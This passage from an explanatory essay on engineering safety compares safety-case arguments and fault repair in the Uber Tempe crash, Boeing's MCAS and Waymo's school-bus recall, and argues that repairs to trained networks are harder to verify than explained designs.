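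They point out that the same is true of most safety activities. No company will build a nuclear plant twice to compare two ways of showing it is safe, and few will publish their safety cases. They also reject the idea that a safety case might make no difference, since it at least takes money from something else. The realistic question is whether a safety case does more good than the alternative, such as a detailed standard that specifies what to build and how to test it.

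Habli and colleagues suggest studying how a safety case might work, as well as whether it does. Writing the argument by hand may help engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that bought its safety case from consultants, or generated it automatically, would get the document without the added understanding. The Nimrod accident fits this explanation but can't confirm it on its own.

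There is even less evidence that confidence in an argument can be reliably quantified. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method would give practitioners trustworthy results. People who propose such methods usually support them with an example that gives a plausible answer, rather than an experiment. This matters for the calculation that turns 95% confidence in a design into a prediction of safe operation, because the result depends mostly on the 95% figure.

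### Finding and repairing a fault

The case for explained designs is stronger after something has gone wrong. In Tempe, investigators could identify the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions, and Uber's engineers could change it. By December 2018 the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with new software, the car identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

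A simulation of one known crash is a weak test by itself, since the engineers knew what the software had to get right. But there was reason to expect the repair to work in other situations too, because software that keeps every object's history does so for a child chasing a ball as well as for a woman with a bicycle. Uber also checked whether the new rules increased needless braking and found that they did not, though its cars were by then limited to 25 mph.

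People can understand a fault and still fail to fix it in time. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor caused the tail to move. In December 2018 its analysis estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March 2019. Regulators then grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States. The final repair was easy to explain. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

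To repair a trained network, its makers collect examples of the situation it got wrong, label the right answers and train it again, which may alter every weight. They then test whether it handles new examples, and rerun old tests in case it has become worse at something else. They can do this without finding out why the network failed.

A recall in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair to a driverless car has worked. Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, and said that five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told it that a software update would solve the problem. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the failures to a software issue, which doesn't tell outsiders whether a network failed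 to recognise the buses' signals or another part of the system responded wrongly to them. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones similarly continued after a recall in June 2026.

Two cases don't prove that learned controllers are harder to repair, and Boeing's first remedy failed with far worse results. Waymo can also update all its cars much faster than an airline can modify its aircraft. But makers know less about a repair they can't explain. Testers can only count how often the retrained network misses a stopped school bus, as they did with stop signs, and they have to count again after the next retraining.

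Makers can avoid much of this by putting the repair outside the network, as Uber did when it turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on. Similarly, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving, until the company could show that the fault was gone. It is easy to see why that would work, even if nobody ever learns why the cars failed to stop.
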